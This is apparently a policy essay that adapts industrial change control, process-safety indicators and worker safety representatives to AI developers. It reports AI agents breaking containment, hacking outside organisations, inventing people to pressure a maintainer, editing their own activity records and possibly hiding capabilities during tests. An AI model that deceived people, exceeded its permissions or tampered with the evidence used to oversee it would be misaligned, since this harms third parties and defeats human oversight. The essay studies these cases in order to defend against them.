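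The standard exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification, so a worker can swap a worn pump for another with the same rating and materials without starting the procedure. Without this exemption, engineers would spend much of their time approving identical parts.

The procedure also applies to some organisational changes. *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter if I Don't Run a Refinery*, a commentary by the law firm Fisher Phillips, cites a 2009 OSHA memorandum on when employers must assess changes such as mergers, staff cuts and budget revisions. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that halved the team reading its safety alerts would have changed its safeguards, even if the model stayed the same.

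### Material change and thorough review offshore

In Britain, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* also require the regulator to accept any revision that materially changes a safety case before it takes effect. The operator must normally submit the revision at least three months beforehand, although the regulator can shorten this period. The regulator can also order a revision. If it does not accept the result, it can suspend the whole safety case, and the platform must then stop operating.

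The regulations give a few examples of material changes, such as moving a production platform to a new location, but mostly leave operators to decide which changes are material. HSE's *Material change to a safety case* (2011) defines a material change as one likely to alter the basis on which the regulator accepted the original case. That can include a new owner with a different management system, or a major change of contractor. Operators have found this definition hard to apply, so the industry's trade body, OEUK, rates example changes on a five-step scale from "Yes" to "No" in its *Guidance on whether a change constitutes a material change*.

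When the regulator considers a material change, it assesses only the parts of the case that the change affects. HSE's *Thorough Reviews* explains that accepting such a change does not postpone the five-yearly review of the whole case. In that review, the operator re-examines the case's basic assumptions. According to the Offshore Major Accident Regulator's *The Offshore Thorough Review Process And Summaries Inspection Guide* (2019), the operator may draw on five years of records of managed changes, including those that nobody considered material, and look at their cumulative effect. At least the leader of the review team should be independent of the people who routinely revise the case.

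The operator sends the regulator a summary of the review within 28 days of finishing it. The regulator may inspect the process but does not formally accept or assess the review. The operator is therefore largely responsible for checking whether its small changes have added up to a large one.

### Thirty-seven new leaders in one review period

Epoch AI found that a new model displaced the most capable one about every seven weeks from February 2024 to June 2026. At that rate, the top model would change about 37 times in the five years between thorough reviews, and nearly twice during the three months' notice for one material change. The figure covers all developers, so no single company would have to write 37 new cases. But it leaves out the changes a developer makes to a model between releases, which could include hundreds to its instructions and tools.

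Changes to software are also easier to test and reverse than changes to a chemical plant. A developer can run the old and new versions side by side, give the new one to 1% of users, and restore the old one within minutes if something goes wrong. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), about AI systems that predict how their surroundings will respond to an action, recommends testing each change on a fixed set of scenarios, deploying it gradually and keeping a version to go back to. These safeguards are good reasons to allow minor changes without months of notice, but they do not help much if the new version does serious damage in its first hour or if the developer has published the weights.

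### What counts as a change to a model

The exemption for like-for-like replacement depends on a design specification, and nobody can write a specification that lists every safety-relevant property of a neural network. A developer can still defend an exemption if the safety argument does not depend on the part that changed, or if tests can reliably detect any difference that matters.

*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) gives an example of the former, using AI systems that analyse data and reach statistical conclusions. If the system can choose only from a fixed set of analyses, and its designers have validated a rule that covers any choice within the set, they can replace the model or edit its prompt without new evidence. The limit on errors comes from the set of permitted analyses, whichever model chooses among them. Few uses of a frontier model are this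 restricted, but an agent whose account cannot make payments is similar in one respect, since a new model using that account could not make them either.

Applied to the main kinds of change, the two conditions give roughly these results:

| Change | Could a like-for-like exemption be defended? |
| --- | --- |
| New weights | Only for claims that do not depend on the model's abilities or behaviour |
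| Further training | Seldom, because even a short training run can remove a model's refusals |
| System prompt, the standing instructions given to the model | Usually, for changes of wording that pass automated tests, but not for changes to safety instructions |
| Tools | Yes for a substitute with the same function and permissions, no for a first connection to the internet |
| Wider access | Yes for more users of a kind the case already covers, up to a stated number |
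| Better prompting methods found by users | No, because they can reveal abilities the original tests missed |
| Removal of a safeguard | No, even temporarily, though a substitute that performs as well against the same attackers might qualify |

Wider access is easy to overlook because the model stays the same. In the previous section's biological weapons example, if wider access raised serious attempts from 100 a year to 1,000, the estimated number of attacks would also increase tenfold.

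Better prompting is the hardest change to fit into an industrial change procedure, because the procedure begins with a request for permission and users who find a better method do not make one. It is more like corrosion, which the operator has to measure because nobody decides to cause it. A developer would similarly have to look for new prompting methods and repeat its tests with them.

AI companies should have a strict rule for temporarily removing safeguards. When Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations, the company was testing them without its usual classifiers and monitoring. An industrial procedure would have required someone to assess the safety effects of removing these safeguards beforehand, which might have led to a check of the internet connection.

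Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that a company building products on another developer's model cannot freeze the system it assessed, because the model may change without notice. A rule modelled on the American duty to inform workers affected by a change could require developers to notify business customers of a material change and keep the old version available while those customers repeat their tests. A customer that modifies the model would need its own change procedure.

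### Measuring the difference between versions

For minor changes, a regulator could rely on automated comparison. *RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of how far an update changes a system's behaviour:

D = requests with a different outcome ÷ all requests tested

An outcome here is a type of response, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. If 30 of 3,000 test requests have a different outcome after an update, D is 1%. The update may have corrected mistakes, but someone should inspect those 30 requests.

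The measure has a serious limitation, which *RADE* acknowledges. If both versions answer a question about a pathogen but only the new one gives dangerous detail, D counts no difference. D can also miss rare changes. If an update affects 1 in 10,000 requests, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 74% chance of containing none of them. A developer would therefore also need to check the content of answers and repeat its tests for dangerous capabilities.

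*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with robots and similar systems, sensibly suggests that targeted tests may be enough for a minor change, but that a change to what the system is authorized to do, or to the hazards it creates, may require evaluating the whole system again.

### Setting limits in advance

A developer can avoid arguing over every change by stating in the safety case how much the system can change before the case expires. For example, the sketch by Buhl and colleagues in the previous section sets margins of one year and 10% of the original training compute.

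This would work better than relying on the developer's judgement of what is material. The time limit also covers improvements made by users, since the year runs out whether or not anyone requests a change. The training limit should be cumulative. Otherwise a developer could add three rounds of training at 4% each, 12% in total, without exceeding the limit.

Neither limit is enough on its own. Removing a model's refusals can take far less than 10% of the original compute, so the case should also expire if the developer trains away a safeguard. The forecast behind the one-year margin can be wrong. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task 20% of the time, the case sets the red line at 50%, and the developer expects better methods to raise the rate to 40% within a year. If users reach 40% after three months, they have used up the margin nine months early. The developer should repeat the test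 regularly with the best known methods, and treat the case as expired when either the year or the margin runs out.

### Dynamic safety cases

Feakins and colleagues cite a 2008 warning about "safety case shelf-ware", documents that companies write and then leave alone. Dynamic safety cases are meant to prevent this by linking the argument to current data. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) traces the idea to Denney and colleagues, who proposed it as a way to maintain assurance throughout a system's life.

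Cârlan and colleagues adapted it to frontier AI in 2024. In their design, as Lee and colleagues describe it, claims in the safety case are "Checkable Safety Arguments" linked to live measurements called safety performance indicators. Software helps people revise the case as the system changes. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the design on a case about cyberattacks. Lee and colleagues have since added a reusable argument structure for systems that keep changing.

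In later work, Denney and colleagues use counts from a running system to update the probabilities in its safety case. Suppose a developer estimates that a safeguard fails 1 time in 1,000, and gives this estimate the same weight as 1,000 observations. After 9,000 more uses without a failure, the estimate falls to 1 in 10,000. If the developer then updates the model and keeps the 9,000 uses in the calculation, it is assuming that the safeguard works equally well with the new version. If it discards them, the estimate returns to 1 in 1,000. A developer that updates its model every week and discards the old data each time may never collect enough to support a strong claim.

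*Towards Safe World Models* calls deciding whether an earlier safety claim still applies to a changed system "assurance renewal". It finds little direct evidence that anyone can automate this for continuously updated systems, and warns that successful adaptation doesn't prove the system is still safe. For now, live measurements seem most useful for prompting people to review a safety case. They are a poor basis for renewing it automatically, partly because no indicator will track a hazard the case left out.

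### Update duties in the EU and California

*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code, treats evaluation as part of a model's entire lifecycle. A developer must give the EU's AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market. The developer must also assess its safety framework at least every 12 months, according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP.

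OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company applies the code. OpenAI will update a model's report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its basis for accepting the risk. The framework's examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, riskier uses or integrations, and a serious incident. For its most capable models, OpenAI will also decide every six months whether the report needs an update. It will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code.

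These triggers resemble the offshore test of material change, and a check every six months suits AI much better than one every five years. The exception for a forthcoming model is harder to justify, because customers may keep using the old model long after its successor arrives. The six-monthly check also covers only the most capable models, although better prompting and new tools can make an older model more dangerous. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that the developer decides what counts as material, which is a more basic weakness. Offshore operators make the same decision at first, but HSE can challenge it and order a revision.

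California's SB 53 relies more on fixed dates. Large developers must review their frameworks every year, publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days, and send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. They must also publish a new report when they release a substantially modified model. But Kwon and Casper find that neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act defines which changes to an internal system require an updated disclosure between the regular ones. An internal agent could therefore gain access to the company's source code the day after a quarterly summary, and the state might not learn of it for three months.

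### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI had to apply change control under commercial pressure after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for work that could run code or use tools with internet access. It later restored a more restricted way to run code and assessed individual workloads before letting them resume. It also halted reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while it strengthened and attacked its research environments.

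The restart was gradual. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and the safeguards. After deciding on 7 August that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, it extended monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools. Some of Astra's training met the new security standards, but many workloads stayed paused until staff could move them to better environments. OpenAI prioritised moving safety and alignment work. It reported significant costs and delays to its research, and estimated that monitoring added 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

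Much of this resembles good industrial practice. Assessing workloads one by one is close to a pre-startup review, and using small runs before a large one limits the damage from a mistake. But the assessment came after the accident. The most important change was probably the models' growing ability to attack computers, which a procedure for approving changes to the test environment would not have caught. A developer needs to reassess its containment whenever a model becomes much more capable, even if the containment hasn't changed.

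OpenAI also decided for itself when the evidence was good enough. It had promised to gather "more evidence of alignment" before restarting the largest run, but had not specified how much. It restarted the run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. An offshore operator whose safety case the regulator had suspended could not make that decision alone.

The new safeguards also needed testing. Under the August rules, staff were supposed to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely critical security violation was false. The job involved in the 20 September containment failure ran for about two and a half hours, so the company seems to have missed its own limit less than five weeks after announcing it. A practice alarm before the restart might have exposed the problem.

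### Small changes that nobody adds up

Suppose a developer allows routine updates that change the outcome of no more than 2% of test requests. It approves 30 updates, each of which changes the outcome of 1%. The latest version could then differ from the one in the safety case on anywhere from none to 30% of the test requests, depending on whether later updates reversed earlier changes or added to them. The developer can measure the total difference by comparing each new version with the one the regulator accepted, as well as with the previous one.

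This test would miss risks that arise only when permissions are combined. One manager lets an agent read the company's source code. A month later, another lets it send messages to outside contractors, and a third extends its unsupervised running time from an hour to a week. Each approval may be reasonable, but together they let the agent send source code out of the company for days before anyone looks. Kwon and Casper explain that internal systems are particularly exposed to this because employees can keep training them and connecting them to other systems without a public release that would prompt a review.

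A long list of approved changes with no assessment of their combined effect is a sign that change control is failing, even if each form was completed correctly. The developer should keep one register of all changes since the last accepted safety case, including changes to staffing and permissions, and make one person responsible for assessing them together. It should carry out a thorough review after every major new model, after any breach of a validity limit, and at least every six months. This review should require the regulator's acceptance, although offshore reviews do not, because a model can change more in six months than an oil platform does in five years.

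## Choosing indicators that warn before an accident

Between reviews of its safety case, a company needs to know whether its safeguards still work. It cannot judge this by counting major accidents, because a dangerous plant can run for decades without one. Companies therefore track smaller failures and the condition of their safeguards, but a badly chosen measure can make a dangerous plant look safe.

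### The injury rate at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), or Baker Panel, found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that it was controlling its major hazards. Injury rates had really improved, but falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one person at a time, have different causes from explosions. A company can reduce falls by fitting handrails even if it neglects pipe inspections.

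An AI developer could make the same mistake by tracking how often its chatbot gives offensive or false answers. Those figures are easy to collect because users complain about such answers, but they are very weak evidence of whether an agent would attack another company's network.

### API's four tiers

After Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) wanted the whole industry to use the same indicators. According to the US National Academies, the CSB asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade body, to develop a national standard with the United Steelworkers union. The result, API's *Recommended Practice 754*, is now in its third edition and sorts indicators into four tiers.

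Tier 1 covers the most serious releases of material from a process. Under API's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022), an unplanned release is in this tier if it kills a worker, injures a worker who then misses work, puts a member of the public in hospital, leads officials to order an evacuation, or causes a fire or explosion with at least $100,000 of direct damage. A large release can count even if it hurts nobody. Outdoors, the threshold is 5 kilograms within an hour for the substances most toxic to breathe and 500 kilograms for flammable gases. The indoor thresholds are a tenth of these amounts.

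Tier 2 covers lesser releases, such as those that cause $2,500 of fire damage or an injury needing more than first aid. For both tiers, API calculates a rate:

rate = number of events ÷ total work hours × 200,000

Keim, testifying for API, explained that 200,000 hours is a year's work for 100 people. A refinery with 1,000 full-time workers and three Tier 1 events in a year would have a rate of 0.3. The count includes contractors' hours but excludes hours worked on major construction projects, which would temporarily lower the rate without making the refinery safer. API chose work hours because the figures are readily available, have some relevance to harm and suit many kinds of plant. It decided that alternatives such as the plant's throughput did not balance these qualities.

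Tier 3 covers challenges to safety systems, in which something went wrong without causing a Tier 1 or 2 event. Keim's examples include a process exceeding its safe operating limits, a safety system having to act, and an inspection result outside the accepted range. Tier 4 covers operating discipline and management system performance. For this tier, a plant might measure the share of safety inspections that are overdue.

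Of its four tiers of indicators, API considers the two that count serious and lesser releases suitable for public reporting, and the other two suitable for internal use at each plant. The internal tiers provide far more data, since a plant with no serious release in ten years may still have a relief valve open every month. But IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, warns that even these leading measures do not predict the future. A growing number of overdue inspections is a good reason to act, but nobody can convert it into the probability of an explosion.

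### Two indicators for each control

The British guidance *Developing process safety indicators* (HSE, 2006), also known as HSG254, tells companies to choose a few critical controls and give each one a leading and a lagging indicator. The leading indicator is a routine check that people are doing what the control requires. The lagging indicator counts the times the control did not achieve its purpose, whether or not anyone was hurt.

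For a maintenance programme, the leading indicator could be the percentage of safety-critical equipment inspected on schedule, and the lagging indicator could be the number of breakdowns caused by worn parts. Watching each control separately is important because the failure of one barrier may go unnoticed until a second or third has failed, as the National Academies note.

HSE also explains what to do when the two indicators conflict. If inspections are on schedule but worn parts keep failing, the programme is probably ineffective. If inspections are late but nothing fails, HSE thinks the company is probably measuring an activity too far removed from the one that prevents failures. That advice seems risky when failures are rare, because a year without any could be luck. The company should catch up on the inspections before deciding they don't matter.

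Each leading indicator also needs a tolerance, the point at which senior managers must hear about a problem. HSE says the management team should set it, not the person responsible for the activity. For an AI developer, this would mean that the team running the evaluations could not decide how late an evaluation can be before senior managers must hear about it.

### Four tiers for an AI developer

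API's tiers carry over to AI fairly well if an unauthorised action by a model takes the place of a release.

| Tier | At a refinery | At an AI developer | A possible measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Serious release | A model harms or attacks outsiders | Outside organisations attacked per quarter |
| 2 | Lesser release | An unauthorised action takes effect, but the developer contains it | Times an agent used an internal password without permission |
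| 3 | Challenge to a safety system | A safeguard stops an attempt | Blocked attempts to reach the internet per 1,000 runs |
| 4 | Management performance | Safety work is late or incomplete | Share of dangerous-capability tests overdue, and share of alerts sent late |

The tiers could also cover misuse by customers. A criminal's successful use of the model in an attack would be Tier 1, a dangerous answer that the developer caught before anyone could act on it would be Tier 2, and a request blocked by a filter would be Tier 3.

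Tier 1 should include attacks that fail. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models on a hacking exercise when an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the agent invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. But none of AISI's safeguards had stopped the agent before it reached the maintainer, and AISI acknowledges that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. A refinery has to count a large toxic release even if the wind carries it out to sea, and an AI developer should likewise count an attack that fails because someone outside the organization was careful.

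Following HSE's pairing, each important safeguard would then have a leading and a lagging indicator. For monitoring, the leading indicator could be the share of staged violations that trigger an alert in time. The lagging indicator could be the number of real unauthorised actions that the developer discovered late or heard about from someone else.

### Measuring the hazard as well as the safeguards

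API's tiers do not track changes in how dangerous a substance is, because a substance like chlorine does not become more toxic over time. But a new AI model can be much better at hacking than the last one, so a developer with every test up to date and no recent incidents could still have safeguards that are too weak.

Campos and colleagues address this with two kinds of indicator. Key risk indicators measure the source of danger, chiefly the model's capabilities, and key control indicators measure how well the safeguards work. The developer links them in advance with an if-then rule. In a fictional example, if a model solves 60% of the problems in Cybench, a set of hacking tests, the developer must protect it to a specified security level. The aim is to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. If the developer cannot meet the required standard, it must pause development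 until it can.

They also want developers to watch for changes outside the company, such as criminals using language models more. This is a useful addition to API's scheme.

The control indicators overlap with the tiers. Campos and colleagues suggest counting jailbroken interactions per month, meaning conversations in which a user gets around the model's safeguards. This is a lagging indicator. It tends to rise as the model gains users, and it can include only the jailbreaks that the developer notices. A score from a jailbreak test before release is a leading indicator that avoids both problems, though real attackers may use methods that the test left out.

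A developer needs both approaches. The if-then rules determine how strong the safeguards must be for a given model, and the tiers show whether those safeguards are working and whether people are maintaining them.

### When the clock starts

OpenAI has published a target that would fit in Tier 4. Help Net Security reports that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. Staff then have another 30 minutes to clear a serious alert or pause the activity.

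The target is much better than a promise to respond quickly, because someone can check whether OpenAI met it. But the response time is measured only from when the monitoring system detects something, so if the system misses a violation for a week, that week isn't counted.

The incident at AISI shows how much a response time can depend on when measurement starts. The agents' unsanctioned activity took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended every run within an hour of that alert, but up to about three days after the first unsanctioned action.

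The response to a prompt alert can also be slow, as in OpenAI's containment failure of 20 September. A developer should therefore report the time from action to alert separately from the time from alert to stop.

Averages would hide the cases that matter most. If 99 alerts take one minute each and one takes three days, the median is one minute and the mean is about 44. A regulator would learn more from the number of late alerts and the longest delay. The developer would also have to search old records for violations that never caused an alert, as AISI is now doing with its past evaluations.

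### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

Counting incidents is easier than turning the count into a rate. AISI ran its hacking exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs. Unsanctioned actions therefore occurred in 8% of runs, with an average of 16 actions per 100 runs. These overall figures don't show the large difference between models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions | Actions per 100 runs |
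| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 | 40 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 | 6 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 | 16 |

The 8% therefore depends heavily on how often AISI used each model. If AISI had used Mythos 5 for every run and the model had misbehaved at the same rate, the figure would have been 21%. The zeros for the five other models are also weak evidence of safety. Those models averaged about nine runs each, and a model that misbehaved in 28% of runs would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of completing nine runs without an incident.

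AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent. The runs were not independent, because some later agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Someone could reasonably describe the same events as 19 actions, 10 runs or a single campaign with a few related incidents.

These figures come from tests that differed from ordinary use. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents open internet access. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear unsolvable within its intended scope. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other conditions, so multiplying 8% by the number of tasks customers give these models would not give a meaningful estimate of attacks.

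The choice of denominator also affects how easily the rate can be manipulated. A developer that split each task into ten shorter runs could cut the share of runs with an unsanctioned action from 8% to 0.8% without changing what its agents did. Hours of agent activity, the closest equivalent to API's work hours, would be harder to manipulate this way, but a faster model can do more damage in an hour.

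Tool calls, such as running a command or opening a web page, are probably the best basis for comparison, because each one is an opportunity for an agent to affect something. Developers should still publish the raw counts. If use of a model grows tenfold and attacks on outsiders grow fivefold, the rate halves while the public suffers five times as many attacks. Developers should also put results from tests without safeguards in a separate column, or a developer that tests its models harder will appear more dangerous than one that barely tests them.

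### Targets, definitions and models that hide things

A company can improve almost any indicator by reporting less. If a manager's bonus depends on having few blocked escape attempts, the easiest way to earn it is to make the detector less sensitive. Campos and colleagues warn that incentives to report good news at each level of management can filter out most of the bad news before it reaches the top. The Baker Panel found that BP had not established a trusting and open environment at three of its five American refineries, including Texas City.

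Companies should therefore not set targets for the number of blocked attempts or other challenges to safeguards. The number could rise because the model is misbehaving more or because the detector has improved, and managers need to find out which. Targets are safer for work that should always happen, such as completing evaluations on time, as long as someone outside the team checks its quality. AI companies may lack such a person. In the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit.

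Comparisons between companies also require shared definitions. The trade magazine Chemical Processing reports that a revision of API's standard raised the Tier 1 threshold for fire damage from $25,000 to $100,000. A refinery's Tier 1 record could therefore improve without any change in safety, because a $60,000 fire might no longer count. AI developers do not even agree on what to count. Anthropic initially counted one incident for each organisation its models had broken into, even where four separate runs were involved. Its total would probably have been higher under AISI's method, which counts distinct actions.

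An AI agent can also tamper with the evidence used to monitor it, which a corroded pipe in a refinery cannot do. In the AISI case, when someone publicly challenged the agent's malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. An indicator based on records that the agent can alter may therefore miss the worst behaviour. Stelling and colleagues note that a model might also conceal dangerous capabilities during tests. The model would then stay below the threshold in an if-then rule, and the developer would never have to strengthen safeguards.

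Developers can reduce the first risk by keeping records where agents cannot reach them. The second is harder to reduce. Staged opportunities to break a rule would help only if the model cannot tell them from real ones, and AISI is still unsure when its agents believed they were in a test. A good result on any indicator that depends on the model's behaviour under observation should be treated as weaker evidence than a bad one.

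### Who would collect the figures

API asks participating companies for their Tier 1 and 2 data at the start of each year and publishes combined figures for American refineries. No organisation does this for AI. Laws that require developers to report serious incidents may produce a list of Tier 1 events, but not the number of runs or tool calls needed to calculate a rate. They would also miss most of the warnings in the lower tiers.

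An industry body could collect the data, as API does, and companies might be more candid with it than with a regulator. But combined figures would be less useful for AI than for refining, because there are only a handful of developers and one could account for most of the incidents. API's experience also suggests that voluntary agreement is slow. The American chemical engineers' safety centre, CCPS, began work on common measures in 2006 and published them in December 2007. API's standard followed in April 2010, five years after Texas City.

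An AI regulator could start sooner with a short list of definitions and correct them each year, recalculating earlier figures whenever a definition changes. It should publish each company's Tier 1 and 2 events, along with the number of tool calls and the safeguards in use. Developers could submit Tier 3 and 4 data confidentially. They would then have less reason to hide blocked attempts and late alerts, and the regulator could see which safeguards are getting worse.

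## Giving employees a formal safety role

The people who run a safeguard often know it is failing before any indicator shows it. Whistleblower law protects some of them if they report the problem. Industrial safety law goes further by giving chosen employees a continuing right to inspect the workplace, read the company's safety documents and comment on its plans.

### Safety representatives in Britain

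Under the *Safety Representatives and Safety Committees Regulations 1977*, a trade union that the employer recognises can appoint safety representatives from the staff. They should normally have two years' experience with the employer or in similar work. They can inspect the workplace every three months, and sooner after a notifiable accident or a substantial change in working conditions. They can also investigate complaints, talk privately to employees, and copy relevant documents that the law requires the employer to keep. The employer must consult them in good time about new technology that affects health and safety, and give them paid time for training and for their safety duties.

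These rights would be of little use at an AI developer that recognises no union. Separate regulations cover employees without a union, but they let an employer inform staff directly instead of through elected representatives, according to Brightmine's *Employee representation and consultation Regulations*.

Offshore workers can elect safety representatives without a union. Under *The Offshore Installations (Safety Representatives and Safety Committees) Regulations 1989* (1989), everyone who works on a platform can vote, including contractors. The manager divides the workforce into constituencies of 3 to 40 people, and each can elect a representative for two years, by secret ballot if more than one person stands. The owner must then set up a safety committee, chaired by the manager, that meets at least every three months.

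Since 1992, offshore representatives have also had the right to see the platform's safety case. They receive a summary that includes any remedial work and its deadline, and can have copies of the parts they need. HSE's *Duty holder consultation with safety representatives in safety cases* explains that operators must now consult them when preparing, reviewing or revising the case. The case must describe how the operator did this, so the regulator can see if the consultation was skipped.

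Neither set of regulations lets a representative stop work. If two or more offshore representatives believe there is an imminent risk of serious injury, the manager must send a written report to a government inspector, and a representative can also write to the inspector directly.

### Participation in America and stopping work in Norway

OSHA's process safety standard requires American employers to have a written plan for employee participation. They must consult employees and their representatives on hazard analyses and let them see the results. Each analysis team must include someone with experience of the particular process. Employers cannot refuse access to protect trade secrets, but they can require a confidentiality agreement. The standard does not provide for elected representatives or give employees the power to stop work.

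In Norway, a safety representative can halt work that puts employees' life or health in immediate danger if there is no other way to avert the danger, according to the Norwegian Labour Inspection Authority's *Section 6-3. The safety representative's right to halt dangerous work*. The halt can go only as far as the danger requires. The representative must tell the employer without delay, and the halt lasts until the authority decides whether work may continue. The representative is not liable for the company's losses. Offshore, under Havtil's *§ 35 Right of the responsible safety delegate to stop dangerous work*, the operation must stop immediately unless the delegate accepts an alternative.

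Research, much of it Norwegian, suggests that representatives help companies set up systematic safety work, warn of problems early and use their power to stop work. Such evidence about what representatives do is encouraging, but weaker than evidence of a fall in accidents. A well-managed company may have both active representatives and few accidents without one causing the other. Fewer everyday injuries would also be poor evidence of a lower risk of explosions, as BP's record at Texas City showed.

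### What AI staff can do in 2026

California's SB 53 protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has not broken the law. This partly addresses a 2024 open letter from current and former AI company staff. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* quotes their objection that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", when many of the risks were not yet regulated. SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. But it protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents from retaliation, so an engineer on another team who discovers a danger may not qualify.

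The EU AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive protects contractors and former employees as well as current staff, but only when they report a breach of the law. Neither law gives staff a right to see documents or stop work. A US whistleblower bill analysed by AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, provides for reinstatement and double back pay, but does not protect an employee who refuses to break the law.

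Contracts used to be a more direct obstacle. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes how OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign broad promises not to criticize the company. Those who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. After this became public in May 2024, OpenAI apologized and promised not to enforce the terms. AIWI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic later removed such clauses from their standard agreements.

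Former OpenAI and Anthropic employees gave evidence to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 13 October 2026. SCL, a British technology law society, reports that they described commercial pressures, contractual restrictions and financial disincentives that can discourage staff from raising concerns. At the same hearing, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*, OpenAI cited its decision to scrap the release of GPT-6.1 Astra as evidence that it takes safety seriously. People who resign over safety are not representative of staff, and the executives who answered them had reasons to reassure MPs. A regulator could learn more from a confidential survey of everyone at the company, like the one the Baker Panel carried out at BP's refineries.

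In July 2026, after the intrusion into Hugging Face, more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which called for slower development of the most advanced systems. Signing it gave them no say over any particular training run. Employees who object strongly enough can resign, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic, but they then lose access to the evidence. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the head of Anthropic's alignment science team backed Coxon's warning.

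### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups that examined the Hugging Face intrusion. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he says the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. Balesni says the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says the company told her she was fired for accessing an executive's email, which she had earlier needed to do for work.

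OpenAI said in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that all three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, which is a problem for other staff deciding whether to speak up.

SB 53 would probably not protect an employee who talked to METR, because it covers reports to public authorities and to certain people inside the company, but an offshore safety representative can seek advice from people on the platform "or elsewhere". In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 also makes it automatically unfair to dismiss representatives for carrying out their functions. An AI law could specify which outside bodies a representative may consult and what they may discuss. It could also require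 the company to give the regulator written reasons before dismissing a representative. The company could still fire someone who leaked its secrets, but it would have to state specifically what had happened.

### A draft of the representative's powers

A laboratory representative could have these rights:

| Activity | Could see | Could stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | The safety case for the run, and alerts with their response times | A run that has breached containment, or that continues after staff miss the deadline for clearing a serious alert |
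| Testing dangerous capabilities | All results, the safeguards switched off, and the agreement with any outside evaluator | A test whose internet connection nobody has independently checked |
| Internal use | The register of agents' permissions and changes to them | An agent's use of a system that the safety case does not cover |
| Release | The draft safety case and recorded dissents | Nothing, but the regulator would have to answer a written objection before accepting the case |
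| Investigation of an incident | Agent logs and interview notes | Deletion or alteration of records |

These triggers are narrower than "danger" because danger from AI is seldom as visible as a gas leak. A representative and a manager could argue for weeks about whether a model is deceptive, but they can quickly establish whether an alert has passed its deadline. The list would leave out some dangers, and a representative should have the right to report those directly to the regulator, as offshore representatives do.

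OpenAI can already stop a job quickly in Control Room, so a representative would mainly need permission to do so. In the containment failure of 20 September, a representative on duty with that permission could have stopped the job sooner than the company did, but only if the alert had reached them too.

Suppose a training run costs $2 million a day in computing and the regulator takes three days to decide whether it may continue. If the developer has saved its progress, the halt costs about $6 million. An accident at SB 53's $1 billion threshold would cost about as much as 166 such halts, so the power to halt a run could pay for itself even if more than 99 halts in 100 were false alarms. This estimate excludes the cost of falling behind competitors, but three days is shorter than delays companies already choose. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reports that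 Anthropic is delaying the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen its safety.

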